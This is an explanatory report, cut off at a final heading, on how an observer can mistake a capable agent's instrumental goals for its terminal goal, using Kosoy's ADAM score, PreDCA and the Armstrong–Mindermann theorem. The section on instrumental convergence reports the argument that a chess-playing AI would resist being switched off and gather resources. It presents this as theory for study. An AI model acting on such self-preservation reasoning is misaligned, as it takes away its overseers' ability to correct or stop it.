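# Why instrumental goals can explain a capable agent's behavior better than its terminal goal

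## Terminal goals, instrumental goals and the problem of telling them apart

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach something else. Philosophers also speak of final goals, or of intrinsic and instrumental value. Observers usually have to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. In some formal accounts of agency, the observer attributes to the agent a goal that is short to state and that its behavior serves well. An observer who follows this rule may mistake a capable agent's instrumental goals for its terminal goal. Capable agents tend to spend much of their time pursuing money, safety and freedom of action, whatever their terminal goals are, and these can be easier to state than the terminal goals they serve.

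Suppose a prospector works a remote valley for ten years, and a neighbor keeps a diary of what the prospector does. The prospector pans for gold and stores it, buys a better sluice, stays out of a shaft with rotten timbers, and turns down a twenty-year lease on a good claim. Then the prospector leaves with the gold and spends all of it buying back a farm the family had lost and restoring it to match an old photograph. The neighbor never learns this. Nearly every entry in the diary fits a prospector who wants gold. The entries also fit one who wants the farm, but they would fit one who wants to pay for a chapel, a ship or a lawsuit too, and nobody reading them would have guessed that the farm had to match a photograph.

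### Means and ends

An agent stops wanting a means when it comes to believe that the means won't achieve its end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there, and takes the keys out again. The essay also gives a numerical example in which someone's sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0, and she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin has no utility of its own and matters only because it changes her chance of living, so a person who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, with no change in what that person ultimately cares about.

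Infants already read behavior this way. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), which tests whether machines understand other agents as infants do, includes scenes in which a removable barrier blocks an agent from an object. The agent takes a key to a lock, which removes the barrier, and then moves to the object. In later scenes the barrier is missing or doesn't block the agent's path. An observer who understood the earlier scenes expects the agent to go straight to the object and is surprised if it goes for the key.

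Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably go together in ordinary circumstances, and that thought experiments help by separating them. Even a single choice can be ambiguous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant meant to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

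The same thing can also be both a terminal and an instrumental goal. *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of someone who wants to own a dog for its own sake and also for company. Our prospector might be fond of gold as well as needing it. This makes the neighbor's task harder, because the gold could be a means, an end, or both.

### Why different ends lead to the same means

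Different terminal goals often call for the same means, which makes it harder to infer an agent's terminal goal from a record of its actions. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard illustration, from the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) on that paper, is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It also has a use for resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

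The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These are called convergent instrumental goals. The rest of this report uses three of them as examples.

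- **Survival.** An agent that still exists tomorrow can act for its goal tomorrow. Bostrom notes that humans seem to value their own survival partly for itself, whereas an artificial agent might place no final value on it and still protect itself.
- **Resources.** Even a modest goal can call for a great many. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check the count, then to check the check, for as long as checking costs it nothing that matters to it.
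- **Open options.** Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals. The refused lease is an example. Whatever the prospector was saving for, a twenty-year tie to one claim would have got in the way.

Researchers disagree about how far the thesis holds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits it into the claim that certain things would help to realize many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue those things. The first can be true without the second, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also treats convergence as conditional, and holds that the recent criticism changes what evidence its defenders need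 to provide. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* adds that a strategy must be better than the available alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't buy it if a $400 ticket would too.

These are good objections to forecasts about what future agents will do. They matter less to the problem of attribution, which arises whenever an agent has gathered resources, stayed alive and kept its options open, and an observer has to explain why. The neighbor would be as puzzled by Thorstad's money-earner, who works for a salary instead of robbing banks, as by the prospector.

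Bostrom values convergence because it helps us predict the behavior of agents whose final goals we hardly know. But we can't learn much about a goal from behavior we could have predicted without knowing it. Suppose the prospector would pan for gold with probability 0.95 whether the final goal was to buy a farm, build a chapel or own a ship. Then watching the prospector pan for gold doesn't change the odds among the three goals. Arbital gives a similar example, in which explorers on a distant planet find giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can be confident that someone built the structure for a purpose, since so many purposes require moving matter and energy efficiently, but for the same reason they have little idea which purpose it was.

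*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which holds that, given an end, certain conditions are necessary for reaching it. Knowing these means does not guarantee that we can identify the end.

### The formal vocabulary

To say exactly when the means will win, we need a handful of terms.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a mathematical model of a world in which an agent acts. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Marklund and colleagues use an MDP with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent is usually in a common state, where the reward is 0. To reach a goal state with a large reward M, it has to pass through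 an intermediate state with a reward of −1.

Those amounts are *rewards*, meaning what a state is worth immediately. The *value function* gives the future reward the agent can expect from each state. If M is 100 and we count a single pass, the intermediate state has a reward of −1 and a value of 99, because the agent loses 1 now and gains 100 next. Reward corresponds to terminal goals, while value also includes instrumental ones. Adding values, unlike adding rewards, can count the same thing more than once. If the prospector's pan is valuable because of the gold, and the gold because of the farm, then adding the values of pan, gold and farm counts the farm three times. The wiki entry *Terminal vs instrumental* warns about this double-counting.

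A *utility function* U assigns a number to each outcome or to each complete history of events. One common way to get this number is to add up the rewards along a history. T is the utility function that expresses an agent's terminal goal, and I is one that expresses an instrumental goal, such as "ounces of gold held".

A *policy* is a complete rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Tarsney calls it a strategy and allows it to assign a probability to each action where the agent randomizes. If the prospector has four options each day and the weather can be good or bad, there are 8 possible days and 8¹⁰, or over a billion, possible ten-day stretches. The policy covers all of them, including those in which the farm comes up for sale in the first week, while a diary records only the one the prospector lives through.

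*Bits* measure both improbability and length. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each halving of a probability adds a bit, so an event with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. The *description complexity* of a utility function U, written K(U), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies U (its Kolmogorov complexity). Switching programming languages changes K(U) by at most a fixed amount, whatever U is. No general procedure can compute K(U), so in worked examples people choose a small language and count the bits in the shortest program.

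A *prior* is an observer's probability distribution before seeing the evidence. A simplicity prior over goals assigns each goal U a weight of 2 to the power −K(U), so each extra bit needed to describe U halves its weight. An observer can also use a *policy prior*, a distribution over policies, to estimate how often an agent would do as well as the observed one by luck.

### When the means is shorter than the end

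Now suppose that an observer explains a policy by the utility function with the best balance of service and brevity. Let g(U) be the bits of success that the policy achieves by the standard of U: if one in 1,024 policies drawn from the policy prior would do at least as well, g(U) is 10. The observer subtracts the cost of stating U. The instrumental goal then beats the terminal one exactly when

K(T) − K(I) > g(T) − g(I).

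The instrumental goal is the better explanation when the bits saved by its shorter description exceed the bits of success lost by ignoring the terminal goal. Suppose "ounces of gold held" takes 20 bits to describe and the farm, with its photograph, takes 70. The farm is then the better explanation only if the prospector's success with the farm is over 50 bits more remarkable than the success with gold, which means at least about 10<sup>15</sup> times less likely to happen by luck.

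The inequality need not hold. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. That goal is very short, quite possibly shorter than any usable definition of "resources", so a preference for brevity would favor the true goal. The agent's behavior also serves the means less well whenever the agent gives it up for the end, as the prospector did by handing over the gold. So the danger is greatest when an agent has a complicated terminal goal but spends most of its life pursuing a simple means.

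There is some reason to think such agents are common among possible agents. Under Arbital's rough definition, a strategy is convergent if at least 90 percent of candidate goals favor it. The candidates are the utility functions that programs of 20 to 1,000 bits can compute, after a filter for those that are practical to compute. The number of programs doubles with every added bit, so before the filter nearly all of them are close to 1,000 bits long. The definition also requires a simple way to tell convergent strategies from the rest. This compares typically long goals with strategies that are simple by definition. But a real agent's goal needn't be a random draw from that list, and a prior that favors short goals would weaken the argument.

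A commenter raised this worry about *PreDCA*, researcher Vanessa Kosoy's write-up of an alignment protocol that infers an agent's utility function in broadly this way. The commenter compares two candidates for what humans want: happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain, and happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. The chemical version is plausibly shorter, and the average person's behavior serves both about equally well, so the protocol would give the chemical version the higher probability. Brain chemistry here is more a crude stand-in for the goal than a means to it, but the probability calculation is the same.

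### Prediction, compression and possession

"What is the best explanation of this behavior?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is which utility function best *predicts* the agent's behavior. The answer depends on where the predictions have to hold. Inside the valley, gold and the farm predict the prospector's behavior equally well as goals. When the farm goes up for auction, someone who thinks the goal is gold will wrongly expect the prospector to keep it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses this question. It derives its model of how a goal-seeking agent would behave from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond what the goal implies.

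Another question is which utility function *compresses* the behavior best, so that goal and behavior together take the fewest bits to write down. Ten years of choices among four daily options take about 7,300 bits as a plain list. "Gold", plus a procedure for pursuing it and a few exceptions, might take a small fraction of that. As *Goals and short descriptions* observes, most such lists can't be shortened at all, so a goal that does shorten one reflects a real regularity in the behavior. The post also observes that any policy can be written as serving some suitably constructed reward. A utility function that simply rewards doing what the observed policy does fits perfectly, but it is about as long as the list and compresses nothing. Short hypotheses often predict well too, which is probably why people assume that the goal that compresses best also predicts best. It may not when the record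 lacks the situations that matter, like the auction.

This leaves the question of which utility function the agent *has* as its terminal goal, though some would deny that this is a separate question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioral approaches, which estimate goals from what a system does, from mechanistic ones, which look for goals in its internal states, and finds problems in both. If a goal is only a useful device for prediction, then the gold goal is as real as the farm goal as long as it predicts the prospector's behavior equally well. That seems hard to accept, because the prospector could have told the neighbor about the photograph.

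Instrumental and terminal goals can be hard to tell apart even in simple systems. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum describes a chess program that maximizes the value of its pieces three turns ahead, and classes this as an instrumental value serving an "implicit terminal value" of winning. Yet someone who inspected the program's code might find the piece count and nothing about winning. Sometimes a means also becomes an end. Arbital suggests human curiosity as an example, because natural selection gave people a drive to learn things for their own sake, whereas a pure maximizer would value information only for its uses. Thorstad cites an artificial agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to want the keys as well. When it was put where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests, so it would be wrong to describe the keys as only a means for that agent.

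## Setting up a score that trades optimality against simplicity

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the PreDCA protocol, worked out such a score in steps between 2020 and 2023. She wanted to know whether an observer who sees only an agent's behavior can tell if the agent has a goal, and what it is.

Kosoy's setting is the usual one in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less in the total. She represents the agent's beliefs about what its actions will lead to by a prior over environments, written ζ (zeta).

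### Two definitions that fail

Every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior, so a definition of goal-directedness that requires only this would count every policy as goal-directed. A *contrived* utility function can simply reward doing what the policy does. For someone who wanders through a town at random, it gives 1 for each step along that exact route and 0 for any other step. Contrived beliefs work too. If the walker is certain that leaving the route leads to eternal torment, staying on it is optimal for anyone who would rather avoid torment.

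Both tricks need long descriptions, because the whole route has to appear in either the goal or the beliefs. A limit on length could exclude them, but any particular limit, such as 100 bits, is arbitrary because description complexity is fixed only up to a constant. Kosoy considered a relative limit instead, requiring the policy to be far more complex than the utility function and the prior together, so that the goal would compress the behavior.

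Unfortunately no policy that is optimal for U can meet this condition. "The optimal policy for U under ζ" is already a description of the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where π is the policy and c is the length of the instructions for finding an optimal one. Perfect chess looks enormously complicated, but a program that searches every possible game and picks the best move is only a little longer than the rules of chess. It would just take far longer than the age of the universe to run.

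### Paying for computation

Kosoy's first fix was to count running time. She treats policies, environments and utility functions as circuits that a program builds, and measures five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. For a trained AI system, building the circuit corresponds to training. She uses the logarithm of each time. Trying every string of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, so on a logarithmic scale, searching for n bits adds about as much complexity as writing them into the program. The complexity measure, C, is the sum of the five terms, each weighted by a "price".

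By her 2020 definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least b bits if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by U, under ζ, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + b.

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favors simple environments, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far the agent's beliefs ζ depart from it. This term penalizes the walker's certainty of eternal torment.

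The inequality has to hold for every policy that does as well as π, so irrelevant habits don't count. Suppose a chess champion hums a long and unusual tune during games. Reproducing the champion's behavior takes extra bits because of the tune, but a silent player could win just as often, so the tune adds nothing to the champion's goal-directed intelligence.

Kosoy soon realized that the definition also works without counting computing resources. She replaced C with ordinary description complexity K and took ζ₀ to be the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each computable environment a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program. The prior itself is not computable. "The optimal policy for U under the Solomonoff prior" is therefore a short description in English but not a program, and K measures only the length of programs. The inequality that ruled out the earlier attempt no longer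 applies. If no computable policy does as well as π, then π is "perfectly goal-directed" and b is infinite.

### The 2023 measure and its variants

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, an overview of her research program, Kosoy reworked the definition into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

ADAM(π) = sup<sub>U, M</sub> [ min<sub>π′</sub> K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ with at least as much expected utility as π. M is a *universal Turing machine*, in effect a programming language. It represents the agent's beliefs, because each language gives its own Solomonoff prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies U and M together, written in a reference language chosen in advance. "Sup" means, roughly, that we use the pair U and M that gives the highest result. So we look for a goal and a set of beliefs that are short to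 state, and under which only a long program could do as well as the agent.

ADAM is infinite for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximizes expected utility under a Solomonoff prior. A computable policy π can't score much above its description length K(π), since π is itself one of the policies that do as well as π. Kosoy therefore reads ADAM as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. There are arbitrarily complex computable policies for which nearly all the bits contribute. Changing the reference language changes ADAM by at most a constant.

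She also gave two variants. Both replace the length of the shortest rival policy with the chance of drawing a successful rival at random:

ADAM′(π) = sup<sub>U, M</sub> [ −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

ADAM″(π) = log₂ of the average of 1 / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π).

In both, π′ comes from a Solomonoff prior over policies, which favors policies with short programs. ADAM″ averages over all pairs of U and M, weighted by simplicity, instead of picking the best pair.

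ADAM′ can't exceed ADAM by more than a constant. For example, if the shortest successful rival is 300 bits long, a random draw has a probability of at least about 2<sup>−300</sup> of producing it, so the logarithmic term is at most about 300. ADAM′ also can't exceed ADAM″ by more than a constant, because the average in ADAM″ includes the best pair. Kosoy left open whether the three measures always differ by at most a constant. She slightly preferred the original ADAM, and she knew that some policies reach the ceiling of K(π) under it.

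A commenter on the 2023 agenda described a more serious problem. A program can approximate the ideal agent for some goal by searching for n steps. Very little code is needed to specify an extremely large n, so the whole agent can be only slightly longer than its goal. It then gets a low ADAM, even though it pursues the goal almost perfectly. The commenter made clear that the argument is heuristic, but Kosoy accepted the point. She regards the version that ignores computation as a toy model, and expects a realistic one to count it, as her first repair did.

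### A score for each candidate goal

ADAM gives a single number to a whole policy. To attribute a goal, an observer needs a number for each candidate. We get one from ADAM′ by holding the agent's beliefs fixed and leaving out the search for the best U:

S(U) = g(U) − K(U), where g(U) = −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π by U).

The observer then attributes the U with the highest S(U) to the agent. Kosoy described the same procedure for ADAM, with the length of the shortest successful rival in place of g(U), and proposed all utility functions at or near the maximum as candidates.

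PreDCA turns the score into a probability, with P(U) proportional to 2<sup>S(U)</sup>. So does *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal for having an AI system infer the utility function of its human operator. This looks like Bayes' rule, with 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> as the prior and 2<sup>g(U)</sup> as the likelihood. But a normal likelihood would be the probability of the observed behavior given the goal, whereas this one doubles each time g(U), the measure of success, rises by one bit. *Finding Goals in the World Model* justifies this as strong prior knowledge that the operator is competent, but notes that a realistic likelihood would rise with g(U) and then fall, because people are intelligent but not perfect.

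The proposal also leaves open whether one bit of success should offset exactly one bit of description, and the suggested way to find the right exchange rate is by trial on simple test agents. The more general score is w·g(U) − K(U), where w is the weight on success. With w = 2, the farm would need only 25 more bits of success than gold to make up for a description 50 bits longer.

### What the observer has to choose

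The formula for S(U) isn't complete until the observer has made four choices, and each can affect which goal wins.

The *policy prior* determines what counts as luck. A uniform prior gives every policy the same probability, so in a world with few states and actions the observer can count the policies. A Solomonoff prior gives more weight to policies with short programs. Suppose an agent reaches a river by taking ten thousand steps north in a row. This would be astonishing under a uniform prior but fairly ordinary under a Solomonoff prior, because "always walk north" is a very short program. The Solomonoff prior seems closer to what we mean by skill, but nobody can compute it exactly, and the choice of prior can change g(U) by many bits.

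The *complexity measure* can be K or something like C. K requires no weights and changes by only a constant between languages. C avoids the problem of short programs with absurdly long running times, but someone has to set the weights. Kosoy thought this might matter less than it seems, because raising the weights can lower an agent's goal-directed intelligence by at most a constant. An observer can also avoid measuring length by listing candidate goals in advance, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows.

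The *prior over environments* represents what the agent believes. The simplest option is to fix this prior, for instance by assuming that the agent knows how its world works, but we may then mistake a false belief for a strange desire. If the prospector avoids a sound shaft because of a rumor, an observer who assumes accurate beliefs has to find some goal that staying out serves.

Another difficulty in inferring the beliefs along with the goal is that different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so halving the probability of some history and doubling its utility leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The prospector may think a collapse unlikely and dread it, or think it likely and mind it less. Kosoy mentions this difficulty in a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* and suggests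 trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

The remaining choice is the *universal machine*, the language in which the observer measures length and, if the priors are Solomonoff priors, probability. Some older measures depend heavily on this choice. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is essentially the reward a policy can expect under a Solomonoff prior, so AIXI scores highest by definition. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices of machine make AIXI behave very badly. With a finite lifetime, one such prior makes AIXI indifferent among all actions. Another can make it stick to any computable policy you like, much as the walker sticks to the route for fear of torment. The bias persists because AIXI doesn't explore enough to discover its mistake.

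ADAM avoids most of this dependence because it searches over machines and penalizes the length of the one it uses. S(U) holds the prior over environments fixed, so defining that prior with a different machine can change the result substantially. Even if the machine affects only the measurement of K, K is fixed only up to a constant, which can be large enough to change a comparison between two goals. If translating between two languages takes 200 bits, K(T) and K(I) can each shift by up to 200 bits, and in opposite directions, so a 50-bit gap between the farm and gold could easily close or reverse. The best defense is to use a language that nobody designed with the candidate goals in mind, and to check that the winner stays the same in several such languages.

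### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a well-known argument that no score of this general kind can work. The argument concerns an observer who already knows a person's complete policy and environment and wants to infer the person's reward function R. Because people make systematic mistakes, the observer also has to infer a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

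Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof lets p be a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function. Citing an earlier result on corrupted rewards, they add that an assistant in this position can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half of the worst possible, where regret is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy.

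This is not too surprising, since nothing so far favors sensible explanations over silly ones. The usual remedy is a preference for simplicity, and the main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann is an argument that simplicity doesn't help. They build three degenerate pairs out of the policy itself:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward function that is always 0;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a contrived reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise;
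- an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the contrived reward function reversed.

Any compatible pair must contain at least about K(π) bits, because applying p to R produces π. Each degenerate pair needs only π and a few lines of code, so it comes close to this minimum. A reasonable account of a human is longer, they argue, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. A pair with the reasonable reward function reversed is about as simple as the reasonable pair. In this version, the prospector hates gold and is consistently and badly wrong about how to avoid it.

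The result depends on the language. One could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code, though it would be strange to rely on a language built to give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their claims for "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that there is no settled definition of those.

### How the score removes contrived goals

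Kosoy disagrees with their conclusion, arguing that a contrived utility function gains nothing under a score like S(U). π serves this function perfectly, but anyone who has the function can recover π by taking the rewarded action at each step, so the function must be about as long as π. With a Solomonoff policy prior, g(U) can't be much above K(π) for any U, since the prior gives π a probability of at least about 2<sup>−K(π)</sup>. The two terms therefore cancel, and S(U) is about 0.

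When Kosoy first proposed her definition, a commenter objected that a short piece of code can always turn a reward function into a policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived function, where the code only has to look up the rewarded action, but not of others. For a goal like winning at chess, the code would have to plan, and planning well adds a lot of complexity, whether we count computing time or use a prior that no program can compute.

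We can score the degenerate explanations using invented numbers. Suppose the shortest program for the prospector's policy is 400 bits long, and the farm goal, still 70 bits long, accounts for 310 bits of success.

| Candidate goal | g(U) | K(U) | S(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters (reward always 0) | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Do exactly what the prospector does | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Do anything except what the prospector does | 0 | 400 | −400 |
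| Keep the farm from being restored | about 0 | 70 | −70 |
| Restore the farm | 310 | 70 | 240 |

If all outcomes are equally good, every policy does as well as the prospector's, so there is no success to explain. The reversed goals score worse because the prospector serves them about as badly as anyone could, and their descriptions still add a complexity penalty.

A commenter on PreDCA pointed out that a uniform policy prior can give the contrived function a high score again. If the prior is uniform over all possible ten-year sequences of the prospector's daily choices, doing exactly what the prospector did is worth about 7,300 bits of success but still takes only 400 bits to describe, so it scores 6,900. The farm would have to account for more than 6,970 bits to beat it, which would require nearly every detail of the ten years to serve the farm.

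Whether all this refutes the theorem is debatable. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that simplicity alone can't identify preferences, and that the observer also needs a "normative" assumption that observation can't supply. S(U) makes such an assumption, namely that the agent is good at getting what it wants. When a reader raised the theorem against *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the reply was that the proposal uses a prior favoring more intelligent agents, which amounts to accepting the theorem and adding the assumption.

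The assumption is plausible for capable agents, which are the ones that matter here, but less plausible for people at their worst. Someone who wants to quit smoking but smokes a pack a day serves the goal "smoke a pack a day" much better than the goal "quit". Armstrong makes a related point in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. We can treat people as having goals to predict what they will do, or to find out what they want so that we can help them get it, and the simplest account may not suit the second purpose.

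### Why instrumental goals survive

Now add "ounces of gold held" to the table, at 20 bits. Nearly everything the prospector did for ten years served this goal, so suppose it accounts for 300 bits of success. Gold then scores 280, compared with 240 for the farm.

Kosoy's reply doesn't help the farm explanation, because gold isn't a contrived goal. The contrived function fails because it contains a copy of the policy, which adds to its complexity. "Ounces of gold held" contains no such copy. The neighbor could have written it down before the prospector arrived, and it would explain the next prospector just as well. It scores very well because it is short and very few policies drawn at random would gather as much gold.

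Changing the exchange rate between success and description doesn't help either, because with these numbers the farm doesn't win at any rate. A heavier penalty on length favors gold, which is the shorter goal. A lighter penalty favors the farm, but it favors the contrived function even more. The farm overtakes gold only when each bit of success counts for more than 5 bits of description, and the contrived function overtakes both at about 3.8.

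Instrumental goals seem hard to recognize by their form, which makes it difficult to ban them from the list of candidates. As Kosoy has remarked in another context, most utility functions can appear as instrumental goals in some situation. The goal of getting gold takes the same 20 bits to describe whether the agent wants gold as a means, like this prospector, or as an end, like a miser.

The difficulty goes away for an ideal agent. If no computable policy serves T as well as the agent does, then g(T) is infinite, and the length of T doesn't matter as long as it is finite. The same agent will usually fall short of the best possible pursuit of I, because it sometimes sacrifices I for T. Some computable policy then serves I at least as well, so g(I) is finite. This is partly why it is reasonable to hope, as Kosoy did, that a perfect agent's behavior nearly determines its utility function. But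 the prospector's policy fits into 400 bits, so g(T) can't be much more than 400. Since g is already 300 for gold, it can be only about 100 higher for the farm, and that difference has to make up for the farm's extra 50 bits of description.

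## Computing the score: an example in which resource gathering wins

Recall that an instrumental goal I outscores the terminal goal T exactly when

K(T) − K(I) > g(T) − g(I).

The right side, the success that the shorter goal leaves unexplained, has a simple meaning when nobody can reach T without also reaching I, as when nobody could buy the farm without first getting the gold. The chance that a random policy matches the agent on T is then the chance that it matches the agent on I, multiplied by the chance that a policy which has got that far also goes on to match the agent on T. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

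g(T) − g(I) = −log₂ Pr(π′ matches the agent on T, given that it matches on I).

The prospector's success at getting gold doesn't affect this comparison. The evidence for the farm as the goal is how unlikely it is that someone else with just as much gold would have ended up with that farm, restored to match that photograph. In the brain-chemistry objection to *PreDCA*, the right side is about zero, so the shorter goal wins even if it is only slightly shorter.

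### The weaver

This constructed example uses numbers small enough to add up by hand. A weaver walks past 40 farms and, at each one, can take or leave a free skein of wool. The weaver then goes home and weaves a band of 60 rows, choosing red or white for each row.

The weaver's terminal goal is to weave a band in one particular pattern, which takes all the wool. So T gives 1 if the weaver has taken every skein and every row matches the pattern, and 0 otherwise. The instrumental goal I is the number of skeins taken. The weaver takes all 40 skeins and gets every row right.

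We also assume that the pattern is incompressible, meaning that it has no description shorter than the 60-bit list of its rows. This is the normal case, since fewer than one in a thousand of the possible patterns have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the list. T therefore needs 60 bits for the pattern. Suppose it needs another 15 for the instruction to check the wool and compare the rows with the list, so that K(T) is 75 bits. "Number of skeins taken" needs only 10 bits.

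We start with a uniform prior over policies. A policy also covers what the weaver would do after leaving a skein behind or weaving a wrong row, but only the 100 choices the weaver actually faces affect the result. Under a random policy, each of these choices is like a coin toss, so the weaver takes all the wool with probability 2<sup>−40</sup>, and takes all the wool and weaves the pattern with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>.

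| Goal | g(U) | K(U) | S(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: take as much wool as possible | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| T: weave the pattern | 100 | 75 | 25 |

The wool scores 5 bits higher than the band, even though the weaver wanted the band and made it perfectly in full view of the observer. The condition is met because naming the wool saves 65 bits of description and loses only 60 bits of success. If we turn the scores into probabilities, as PreDCA does, the wool is 32 times as probable as the band.

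The pattern doesn't raise T's score, because each row adds one bit to the weaver's success, g(T), and one bit to the length of the goal's description, K(T). With a band of 1,000 rows, g(T) would be 1,040 and K(T) would be 1,015, so the score would still be 25. More farms wouldn't change which goal scores higher either, since another 40 skeins would add 40 bits to both scores. The scores differ only because the other instructions in T take 15 bits, while I takes 10.

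Five bits is a narrow margin. If each bit of success counted for 1.1 bits of description, the band would win by 35 to 34. A change of programming language could also easily reverse the result. So the example shows that the wool can win, not that it must, when the observer sees everything and the agent performs perfectly on its terminal goal.

### A shorter record

The margin is much wider if the record stops when the weaver gets home, so the observer sees only the gathering. T and I then account for the same 40 bits of success, because both require all the wool, but T still takes 75 bits to describe.

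| Rows in the record | S(T) | S(I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35 | 30 |
| 30 | −5 | 30 |
| 60 | 25 | 30 |

A score of −35 is worse than the score of about 0 for "nothing matters", so an observer who happened to guess the exact pattern would have to rate this correct guess below the hypothesis that the weaver has no goal. Each further row raises T by one bit, but the weaver finishes the band before T catches up.

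This is reasonable in one way, because nothing in the gathering points to this pattern rather than one of the other 2<sup>60</sup> − 1, so an observer shouldn't be confident in it. But an observer who names the wool as the terminal goal goes further and in effect rules out that the wool is *for* anything. The comparison would be much less lopsided if the observer added up the weights of all the possible patterns instead of testing them one at a time. A longer record can also favor T. A second band in the same pattern would add 60 bits to g(T) and hardly anything to K(T).

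### A less thorough gatherer

So far the weaver has taken all 40 skeins of wool, as someone who wanted nothing else would. Now suppose the weaver takes 10 percent less, or 36 skeins. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences of choices, 102,091 include at least 36 skeins. I's success, g(I), therefore falls by over 40 percent, from 40 bits to about 23.4, and S(I) falls from 30 to about 13.4.

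Whether this helps T depends on why the weaver left the four skeins. If the weaver overlooked them, T scores far lower than I does. As defined, T assigns no value to a band without all the wool, so every possible policy does at least as well as the weaver's, g(T) is 0, and S(T) is −75. A goal that can be partly met, like an amount of wool, still gets some credit when the weaver falls slightly short.

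But perhaps every tenth skein was moth-eaten and the band needed sound wool. We can write this exception into T for about 5 bits. The weaver has then done exactly what T requires, so g(T) is 100 again and S(T) is 20, which beats the 13.4 of plain "wool". But the observer can write the same exception into the instrumental goal, which becomes "sound wool", with 15 bits of description and 40 bits of success. It scores 25, so it still leads T by 5 bits. The observer has learned more about which wool the weaver wants, but not why the weaver wants it.

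The outcome is different if the pattern itself explains the gaps, so that anyone who knew it could work out which four skeins the weaver wouldn't need. T then accounts for the gaps with almost no extra description and still scores about 25. An observer who doesn't mention the pattern has to list the gaps, which takes about 16.5 bits because there are 91,390 ways to choose 4 skeins out of 40. This lowers the amended instrumental goal's score to about 13.5, well below T's.

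When an agent gives up some of its means, those sacrifices favor the terminal goal as an explanation only if they are easy to describe for someone who knows that goal and hard to describe for anyone else.

### Simpler and looser patterns

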